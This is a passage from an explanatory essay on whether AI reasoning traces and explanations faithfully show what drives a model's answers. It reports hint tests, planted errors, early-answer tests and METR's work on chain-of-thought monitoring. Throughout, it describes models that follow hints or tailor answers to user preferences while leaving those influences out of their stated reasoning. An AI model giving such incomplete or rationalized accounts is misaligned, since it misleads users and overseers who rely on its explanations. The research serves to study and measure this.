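That decision is also part of OpenAI's argument for hiding the chain of thought, since a chain without that training may contain things the company doesn't want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the chain has disadvantages, and said it tries to make up for them partly by training the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in the answer.

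In late 2026, ChatGPT's users still get a summary of the model's reasoning, not the raw text. Developers using OpenAI's API get a summary only if they ask for one, although they pay for the hidden reasoning tokens. They also can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6.2 Astra, which rules out the simplest way to find out what the reasoning contributes.

When OpenAI introduced more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model reviews the raw chain of thought, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas (*OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process*, 2025). A reader of the summary can't tell what the model removed or simplified.

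There is little evidence on how well summaries match the original reasoning, because outsiders rarely see both. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering some hidden reasoning. For Claude models working on programming problems, it was about five times as long as the summary. The paper also compares summaries with the reasoning behind them for 18 math problems solved by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 solved by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found oddities consistent with a weaker model summarizing a stronger one's work. The comparison covers too few problems, all of them math, to show how often summaries mislead people who ask for advice.

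In 9 of the 18 Claude cases, the hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. The problems came from a 2025 exam, so Claude may have memorized some answers during training. A summary that kept the derivation but left out the early answer would make a memorized answer look calculated.

It is harder to establish what the apps display, and the display changes. In a hands-on comparison from May 2026, gentic.news described a short list of steps in ChatGPT's main window and a sidebar with a full audit of calculations, code and deductions. OpenAI's statements conflict with the description of the audit as full, so the sidebar probably held a longer summary along with any code that ran. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user of OpenAI's coding tool complained that the summaries had disappeared from Codex on July 9, 2026, although the API still supplied them.

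The same comparison found that Claude's display was more condensed, with calculations and code harder to see, and that Gemini's app had nothing similar. For developers, *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed the companies' documentation in May, lists settings that return Claude's reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all, and says the Fable and Mythos models return none by default. By August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* described only a summary. Google let developers view Gemini's thinking next to the response in its Agent Studio console.

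According to OpenAI, GPT-6 may begin a reply in ChatGPT while it is still thinking and add more detail later. The opening sentences can't depend on thinking that came after them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a short preamble that may appear before the reasoning starts, so the preamble can at most be a plan. Users can also add instructions while the model is thinking, so one good use of the reasoning summary is to catch a wrong assumption early. If the summary refers to a healthy adult, a user with kidney disease can correct it before the answer is finished.

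### Asking for an explanation afterwards

Users can ask any model "Why did you recommend that?" without preparation. The reply may include considerations that the answer left out, which the user can check against other sources. However, the model writes this explanation after the answer, so it is weak evidence of what produced the answer.

OpenAI's newer models keep their earlier reasoning by default, but the API removes it when a conversation moves to a less capable model. Starting with GPT-6.2, the API also removes it when a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation.

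A user can test how much a convincing explanation proves by pasting the question and the opposite recommendation into a new chat and asking the model to explain why that recommendation is right. If the second explanation is just as persuasive, the persuasiveness of the first is not evidence of why the model chose its original recommendation.

### Splitting the question into parts

A reasoning model often breaks a problem into parts without being told to, but the parts share one context, so anything in it can affect any of them. Splitting the question across separate chats limits this. For the sore back, the user could ask in one chat whether people with chronic kidney disease can take ibuprofen for a few days, and in another what else relieves back pain. The user would then give a third chat only those two answers and ask what to do until Monday.

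With memory and custom instructions off, the remark "I always take it" can't affect any of the replies, because none of the chats contains it. The user can know this without trusting the model's account. The user can also reverse one of the partial answers, rerun the last step and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the model may be ignoring the partial answers and answering from what it learned in training.

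The main danger is splitting the question badly. For example, some blood pressure tablets make ibuprofen riskier for the kidneys, but neither of the two questions covers that interaction. A model can propose the split, but then its choice of parts is also unexplained. Each partial answer still comes from the same kind of hidden computation, so splitting narrows down what could have influenced an answer but doesn't show how the model reached it.

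### Having a computer run the steps

A model can plan a calculation correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. If it writes the plan as a program, a computer can do the arithmetic. For the rent question, the program could be:

```
rent = 1150
first_half = 6 * rent
second_half = 6 * rent * 1.04
print((first_half + second_half) / 2)
```

The computer returns 7,038, and we know these four lines produced it. Anyone can rerun them and get the same result. You can test an assumption by changing one number instead of comparing dozens of replies. This works well for sums, dates and rules with clear conditions, but not for deciding whether the apartment is worth the money.

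The program may still solve the wrong problem. If the higher rent in the lease starts in the sixth month, the tenants pay the old rent for five months and the new rent for seven, or $7,061 each. The program above would still run without an error and return 7,038, and only someone who compared the code with the lease would notice the mistake.

The code also doesn't show why the model wrote it that way. The model may have misread the lease, or relied on an old chat in which the tenant described the increase wrongly. Finding out requires removing the old chat and checking whether the code changes.

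The guarantee covers only the program's output. The model still writes the reply and can misquote that output. It can also skip running the program, as ChatGPT-CARE did. A tenant who wants to be sure can ask for the code and run it outside ChatGPT.

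## Testing whether the stated reasons include what moved the answer

Researchers can test a model's explanation by deliberately adding something that influences its answer. They then know at least one thing that moved the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it. This test is useful because nobody can rerun the reasons a model gives for advising against ibuprofen the way a tenant can rerun the rent program.

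### The hint test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favors option C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer switches to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases mention the hint.

Cases where the answer stays the same drop out because a model that ignored the hint has no influence to report.

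Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. The hint always points to a wrong option that the model didn't choose the first time.

| What happens when the hint is added | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | 680 |
| The answer switches to the hinted option | 240 |
| The answer switches to one of the other two options | 80 |

If 60 of the 240 explanations mention the hint, the rate is 25%. But replies vary by chance, so some of those answers would have changed anyway. The 80 switches to options that no hint recommended show how often this happens. They are spread over two options, about 40 each, so about 40 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. The hint caused the other 200:

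corrected rate = 60 / (240 − 80/2) = 60 / 200 = 30%

This assumes that a model changing its answer by chance is equally likely to switch to any other option. That is doubtful when the hint is right, because a model that got a question wrong may well get it right on a second try without the hint.

Users can apply the same arithmetic to their own questions. In the invented ibuprofen figures, the remark that the user "always takes it" accounted for about 35 of the 40 go-aheads in every 100 replies. If 14 of the explanations for a go-ahead mention the remark, the corrected rate is 14/35, or 40%. The 60 refusals are also worth checking, because if they mention the remark just as often, the model may only be repeating what it was told.

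### What the first tests found

Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In the version described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the right answer to every example question in a prompt was in the same position, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

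*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay about this research, treats the result as evidence against the simplest picture of how a chain of thought works, in which the question shapes the written steps and those steps alone determine the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which are reasoning models, unlike GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Some hints were a professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system, along with the answer. Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

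Anthropic illustrates the problem with a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk. A hint points to fish, the wrong answer. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. A reader could check the argument against other sources but could not know why the model answered fish.

The researchers also used rewards to train a model to follow wrong hints. It learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. One would expect this when the reward depends only on the answer.

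Reasoning models still do better than ordinary ones. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. The advantage remained after they accounted for models that mention hints indiscriminately. They suspect that using fixed rules to reward right answers encourages more faithful reasoning, but they lacked documentation on how some of the models were trained.

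How often the models mentioned a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. In Chua and Evans' early results for two other reasoning models, the models mentioned a professor's opinion about half the time, and a black square marking the favored option 17% to 28% of the time. When the hint was a user objecting and asking "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero. If ChatGPT changes its answer because a user doubted it, the new explanation may not mention the doubt.

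### One model, four different rates

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which they mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

R1 was among the 12, so three studies now have figures for it.

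| Study | DeepSeek R1's mention rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with a keyword search followed by three other judges | 94.8% |

The last two rows are for the same experiment and differ only in how a mention was defined. Young's hints were also blunter than Anthropic's, so they were probably easier to mention, and R1 itself may have changed between the studies.

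A 2026 rerun of Anthropic's test on thirty models suggests that the measured rate also depends on the judge. When Claude 3 Opus judged R1's chains of thought, the mention rate was close to Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same chains far more faithful. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was right. A mention rate on its own is therefore a poor way to grade a model, but comparisons within one study that uses the same judge and questions are more informative.

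In Young's study, models mentioned a hint about unauthorized access in 79.4% of the cases where it changed their answer, and a professor's opinion in 53.9%. They were least likely to mention a claim that they had chosen the hinted answer in a previous conversation, at 35.5%. This last result is relevant to ChatGPT because its memory can contain this sort of information.

### Right hints and wrong hints

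Models can be more likely to acknowledge harmful hints than helpful ones, much as a person may argue with bad advice but accept good advice without mentioning it. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles, some with hints. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases, but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints.

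Cornish and Rogers found that R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint. The hints evidently changed how R1 worked, even if it may have solved those puzzles without needing them.

The 2026 rerun found the same tendency in all thirty of its models. It counted an explanation only if the explanation both mentioned the hint and relied on it to reach the answer. Such explanations were more common for wrong hints than for right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. When mentions alone were counted, the median gap was about 21 points. Part of the 34-point gap also arose because some switches to the right answer may not have come from the hint. On about 41% of the questions that models had got wrong, they got the right answer at least once in five tries without a hint. Excluding those questions reduced the 34-point gap to 19 points.

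Averaging results across right and wrong hints can therefore mislead. A test that uses only wrong hints, as Young's did, will tend to overstate how complete explanations are when the influence is helpful.

### What reaches ChatGPT's users

Most of these rates are for the raw chain of thought, which ChatGPT doesn't show. Young also searched the chains and the final answers for hint-related keywords, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, the figures were 93% and 0%.

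Keywords are a crude measure, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question may not give any reasons. Young's description of models "systematically" suppressing the hint goes further than this evidence supports. Still, anyone who reads only the answer will miss many influences that the chain reveals.

The 2026 rerun included ten GPT models. GPT-5 mentioned hints fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, even though they followed wrong hints more often than many of the other models. For these models, the judge could read only the reasoning summary and the reply. The hidden reasoning may have mentioned the hints, but that would be little help to ChatGPT's users, who can't see it either.

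Anthropic had reported that its newer Claude models used hints so rarely that the test was no longer very informative about them. In the rerun, they still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. Better resistance to wrong hints is good for users, but it leaves researchers fewer cases for testing the explanations.

### Preferences that arrive through memory and tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) puts it elsewhere. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has information suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. Other scenarios use different preferences, such as skepticism or deference towards experts.

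The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, Slack messages and browsing history. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The chain of thought counted only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not if it just mentioned the preference.

All 15 open-weight models recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to work out the preference from raw material. To see how many answers this affects, Gema and colleagues combined two rates:

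unreported tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that report it)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those report it, 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow it without reporting it.

But an answer can match a preference without being caused by it. Each scenario was run with both preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match half the time. The overall match rates were between 43% and 58%, so some apparent tailoring may have been coincidence. This is less of a problem for the comparison between messages and tools, because the wording was the same and answers matched the preference about as often in both.

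Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap between messages and tools. Asking models to name the source of relevant information narrowed it for seven of the 15 models, but some of those mainly reported less of the tailoring that came from messages, rather than more of what came from tools. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

ChatGPT seems to receive saved memories through the system prompt, which Gema and colleagues didn't use to deliver preferences. Their results are closer to what happens when an assistant searches someone's email. They still suggest that custom instructions telling ChatGPT to name the memories it used don't replace asking the question again with memory switched off.

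### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and explanations might be better in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for problems without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Unless X and Y are the same size, one answer should be yes and the other no. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified it each time.

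A tenant could ask ChatGPT ten times whether the Elm Street apartment is better value than the Oak Street one, and ten times whether Oak Street is better value than Elm Street. A single contradictory pair would prove little, because a model that answered at random would contradict itself half the time. But if ChatGPT says yes nine times out of ten in both directions, it probably leans towards yes, or towards whichever apartment comes first. If its explanations for those eighteen answers mention only rent and floor space, they leave out the wording of the question, which probably had a large influence.

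The method shows that something other than the stated comparison affected the answers, but it doesn't show what. A hint test can identify the influence because it starts from a known one, but it is less realistic.

Arcuschin and colleagues also documented chains in which the model makes a mistake and then continues as if it hadn't. Barez and colleagues give an example in which the model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to add up the sides, so the written calculation can't have produced the total. A careful reader can spot this without an experiment, as with the rent calculation that reached 7,038 from a wrong figure.

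### Is an explanation that omits the hint unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, meaning a reliable understanding of how a model reaches its answers. The dispute is mostly about whether it is sufficient. It is easier to accept that it isn't necessary, since researchers could in principle study the model's internal computation instead.

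Their argument starts from a demanding definition of a faithful chain, in which the answer depends on the steps and no important cause is missing. They also want the reasoning to be sound but don't strictly require it, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

Next, they argue that chains often fail this standard. Much of their evidence comes from hint tests. They also cite mistakes that the model corrects without saying so and shortcuts that the chain leaves out. Finally, they argue that people rely on chains anyway. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain accurately describes the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. (The 2025 version of the paper, by Barez and colleagues, used a different classification and put the overall figure at almost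 25%.) If chains can be unfaithful, those methods need other support.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) object to using hint tests as evidence of unfaithfulness. A model's computation involves many things at once, so a chain of thought that compresses it into a line of text will always leave something out. They argue that a chain that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

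Part of this disagreement is about how to define faithfulness. Barez and colleagues include completeness in their definition, so a chain of thought that omits an important cause is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava treat faithfulness and completeness as separate, but they also offer evidence that chains that don't mention the hint can still affect the answer.

They first scored the same chains with other measures of faithfulness, including tests that alter the chain. In some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed one of these. Passing shows that the chain affected the answer in some way, but a chain can do that and still leave out the hint.

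#### What faithful@k measures

Zaman and Srivastava's second piece of evidence is a measure called faithful@k. They sample k chains of thought and check whether at least one mentions the hint. In some settings the rate reached 90%. They take this to mean that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight limits on how much the model can write.

There is a simpler reason for the rate to rise. If each chain has an independent probability r of mentioning the hint, then

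faithful@k = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If each chain has a 20% chance of mentioning the hint (r = 20%), at least one of ten chains mentions it 89% of the time. This measure has to rise with the number of chains, k, unless r is zero. Zaman and Srivastava respond that it rose steeply for a professor's opinion and hardly at all for subtler hints in many models, which suggests to them that the kind of hint determines whether a model can report it. But different values of r could produce much the same pattern, since with r at 1% the rate for ten chains is only about 10%.

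Drawing more samples also doesn't give any single chain of thought more space. Anthropic found that chains omitting the hint were substantially longer on average than those mentioning it, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions.

For a user, faithful@k is more useful for finding possible influences than as a score. Someone who asks for a recommendation ten times may see a reason in one reply that the other nine leave out, and can then test it by asking again without that fact. But users normally read and act on a single reply, so the relevant rate for them is r.

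#### How an unmentioned hint can work through the chain

The third piece of evidence is the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through changes to the chain. Their method pairs questions with mismatched chains, as in this invented example.

| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
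| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint, but not mentioning it | 40% |

Adding the hint while keeping the old chain raises the probability by 20 percentage points, which is the direct effect. Keeping the plain question but swapping in the new chain raises it by 30 points, which is the indirect effect. The new chain evidently supports the hinted answer, and it moves the model toward that answer even when the question doesn't include the hint.

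When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all the small models Zaman and Srivastava tested. Chains that never mentioned the professor still helped to produce the answer, so not all of them were written after the fact. When the hint was metadata that stated the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, and they suggest that this kind of hint encourages rationalization.

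Only 36% of the mentions the judge model reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results, so the judge's errors probably don't overturn their conclusions.

Calling an explanation incomplete instead of unfaithful doesn't make it any more informative for the person reading it. If the remark "I always take it" leads ChatGPT to argue that ibuprofen is safe, and that argument determines the advice, then the stated reasoning did affect the answer. But the user still doesn't learn that the remark influenced it, and they might well reject the advice if they knew.

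The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain that omits a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful, but they don't claim that all chains are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain that omits a shortcut can be "lossy, not false", and that chains are useful for communication and monitoring. Both papers recommend checking chains with other methods. The evidence supports Barez and colleagues' view that a chain isn't enough by itself, and also Zaman and Srivastava's view that failing a hint test doesn't make a chain worthless.

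Barez and colleagues consider the objection that people rationalize too. A doctor may recognize an illness at a glance and then justify the diagnosis from a textbook, and the justification still helps a colleague check it. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields others can question people and compare their accounts with records, whereas readers often accept a model's chain of thought without checking it in these ways.

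### Hints that are too complex to use without writing

A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing about it, because reading the hint takes no visible work. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines what happens when using the hint does take work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B on math problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers with no options to choose from, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

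METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, two colleagues email about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. One of them remarks that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long, then add 4 to get 15.

METR asked each model to solve the clues without writing out its reasoning. A clue counted as requiring a chain of thought if the model's estimated probability of getting the right answer was 1% or less. Among the 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it had worked out the clue nor mentioned using it.

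This result is much better than 25% or 39%, but METR used a looser standard. A chain passed if it showed every major step in working out the clue, even if it gave a false source for the numbers. In one of METR's illustrations, a model claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and gives the clue's answer. When METR required the chain to mention the clue, models weren't reliable even on complex clues.

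METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the model being tested had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where the model had and 96.2% of those where it hadn't. It did almost as well with simple clues that the model often didn't acknowledge in its chain, presumably because an answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the chain doesn't contain a real solution.

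These rates make chains useful for monitoring, although false alarms would be common if clue use were rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models follow clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

METR's result is most reassuring about influences that take several steps to act on, such as a lease clause that changes how to calculate the rent. It is less reassuring about a user's political views, a remark about a habit or an "Are you sure?", because a model can respond to any of these without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can also do much harder math without written steps than earlier models could, so some clues that required a chain of thought in 2025 may no longer need one.

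## Testing whether the written steps determine the answer

A chain of thought can mention every influence on an answer and still have no effect on it, if the answer was determined before the model started writing. Most hint tests can't detect this because they change only the question, whereas step tests change the chain itself.

The five-line solution to the rent problem gives the new rent, 1,196, on its second line and ends with 7,038 for each tenant. A researcher can interfere with it in three ways:

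- Cutting: stop the chain after the second line and ask for the answer at once. If the model still says 7,038, it didn't need to write the other three lines.
- Planting an error: change 1,196 to 1,186, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If it ends at 7,008, it used the written figure.
- Resampling: keep only the first line, have the model finish the solution many times and count how often it reaches 7,038. Then do the same with the first two lines. The difference between the two rates is the effect of the second line.

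Lanham and colleagues introduced the test of cutting the reasoning short in 2023, calling it "early answering", along with a test that removes steps (recounted in Jia and Mu, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that chains of thought may not be faithful, especially in larger models. A possible reason is that larger models can do more of a problem before writing anything.

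### Answers that settle early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) applied the cutting test to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain, they made the model choose an answer immediately. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the chain up to that point and say which answer, if any, the model had reached. They call the reasoning performative when the forced answers already match the final ones but the text still reads as undecided.

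On MMLU, the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, well before Gemini could tell from the text what it would be. On GPQA-Diamond, they matched much less often at first and improved as the chain went on, at roughly the same rate as Gemini's readings. The researchers measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, where 0 means no difference. For R1, it was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.334 and 0.185, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

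In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before R1 wrote anything, a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal numbers) put R1's confidence in its final answer above 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

Early confidence doesn't always make the rest of the chain redundant. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe showed R1 reaching 90% confidence in an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3 and changed its answer. Cutting the chain just before that step would probably have produced the wrong answer.

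Signs of hesitation in the text are some evidence that the model is uncertain. In MMLU responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in its other responses. However, Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model expressed doubt and when its confidence shifted.

Reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer can still accurately explain that answer. A model might settle on advising against ibuprofen as soon as it processes the user's kidney disease, then write several sentences explaining that the disease makes the drug risky. Its answer would be the same without those sentences, but the disease would still be the reason for it. Removing the disease from the question would confirm this by changing the answer.

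### Errors planted in the chain

Jia and Mu tested whether models follow a wrong step. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google. They gave it school math problems from GSM8K, questions from MMLU and difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, then kept the 7,691 questions it answered correctly in at least three steps.

For each chain, they altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operation, for example replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. On the other two sets, they used five verbal errors, including confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one and inserting a misleading analogy.

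A language model then sorted the 21,238 continuations by whether Gemma ignored the error and carried on correctly, pointed it out and corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

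Gemma almost never followed an error in easy arithmetic, but did so about 40% of the time on the hardest set. It followed errors near the start of a chain more often than later ones (33.5% versus 22.5%), partly because more steps were left to build on them.

The split between ignoring and correcting is unreliable. When Jia and Mu reworded the sorting instructions, the share of recovered answers that counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. The rate of following errors is much more reliable. Two people who labeled 500 continuations agreed with each other every time on whether Gemma had followed the error, and they agreed with the published label 96% of the time.

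Most of the disagreement with the published labels on that point was about BIG-Bench Hard, where automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample, the rates based on human labels were 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard. The rate still rises with difficulty, but 40.9% is probably too high.

#### Separating difficulty from the type of error

The table above also doesn't separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of error type, because the easy set had numerical errors and the harder sets had verbal ones. Jia and Mu therefore added the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task. The figures are the rates at which Gemma followed the error.

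| Type of error | Easy arithmetic | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty raised the rate by 60.6 points for numerical errors and 12.1 points for verbal ones. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a figure misled the model about as often as doubling it and adding 3.

Jia and Mu calculate that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains, and the type of error for only 0.8%. The second figure understates how much the type of error mattered on hard arithmetic, where a numerical error misled Gemma over three times as often as a verbal one. On two other tasks, logic and counting objects, numerical errors misled it slightly less often. An error apparently does the most damage when it affects something that the language model needs for the answer and can't easily work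 out again.

Comparing subjects within MMLU gives stronger evidence that difficulty matters, because the question format and the types of error stayed the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

#### Other models and the limits of the test

| Rate of following errors | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
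| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed more errors, which suggests that models follow more errors on questions that are harder for them. The DeepSeek model was also less accurate than Gemma on every set, but it mostly followed fewer errors. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training as a reasoning model, which seems to have taught it to check its work.

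That habit helps the user, because a model that catches a wrong rent figure gives a better answer than one that uses it. But if the model doesn't mention the error, the printed steps contradict the answer, and they will mislead anyone who checks them to see how the model reached it.

All three models are tiny compared with the ones behind ChatGPT, and the errors are artificial, including some sentences no model would write by itself. Jia and Mu argue that planting errors still resembles real situations in which a model receives a wrong step it didn't write, such as a faulty search result or reasoning that someone has edited. They changed only one step at a time, and several errors that agreed with each other might mislead a model more often.

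### Which steps change the odds

Planting an error shows what a model does with a bad step. Du and colleagues measured what each step of the model's own reasoning contributed, by resampling. They define a step's importance as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question plus the chain so far, and a is the next step. V is the probability that the model, continuing from s, ends with the answer it originally gave. Q is the same probability after step a is added. A is the change from V to Q, and it is negative if the step makes that answer less likely.

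In one solution to a competition geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check itself. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which didn't change the probability. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This check uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, so the measure A was 0.42. A reader would have had little reason to treat the two checks differently.

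Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations at every step, using small Qwen3 models and 180 math problems. With 50 continuations per step, the difference between two steps' rates has a margin of error of about 20 points when both rates are near 50%. To reduce this noise, they looked for shifts that lasted across many neighboring steps. They counted a step as important if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points.

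Few steps qualified as important. For the smallest model with its reasoning mode off, 1.8% of steps did. Answers to the hardest problems almost always contained at least one important step, while answers to easy ones often contained none. This agrees with the results on planted errors.

#### Can a reader pick out the important steps?

Du and colleagues next had four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion weights, read the solutions and rate how much each step mattered. The ratings were better than chance but poor. The best model's score was about one ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

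Training the judges on measured examples helped, mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better trained judges ranked highest in those solutions, 55% to 60% were important, close to the measurable maximum of about 61%. In solutions that ended in the right answer, only 8% to 16% of the top-ranked steps were important, against a maximum of 72%. Part of the gap may arise because the important step in wrong solutions was often the one where the model wrote down its final answer, and that step is easy to guess.

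People or stronger models might make better judges. Still, these results give readers of a chain of thought reason to doubt that the most striking step decided the answer. ChatGPT's users have less information than the judges because they see only a summary.

A related experiment used 100 everyday moral conflicts, similar to the question about the sister's wedding, in which readers had largely agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one important step. When given a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained an important step. The hint seems to have determined the answer, so the written steps had little effect on it.

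#### What an importance of zero means

A step can have an importance of zero and still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that the model always solves correctly. The probability of the right answer is 100% before and after each step, even though the model may need to work through the parts to answer.

The same point weakens their conclusion that a problem is effectively solved before the response begins if the right answer is likely from the very first step. The share of solutions that fit this description rose from 24% to 61% with reasoning mode on. But each continuation includes all the reasoning that the model goes on to write. A model that needed forty lines to find an answer, and always got it right, would therefore also seem to have solved the problem from the start. Cutting the chain off after the first line would show whether the model could find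 the answer without the other thirty-nine.

### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including several available only as a service. They had each model reason step by step, deleted one sentence of the reasoning and asked for the answer again. They also gave the model only one sentence of it. The table shows results for three models.

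| Model | Movie reviews: deleting a sentence changed the answer | Movie reviews: one sentence was enough | School math: deleting a sentence changed the answer | School math: one sentence was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
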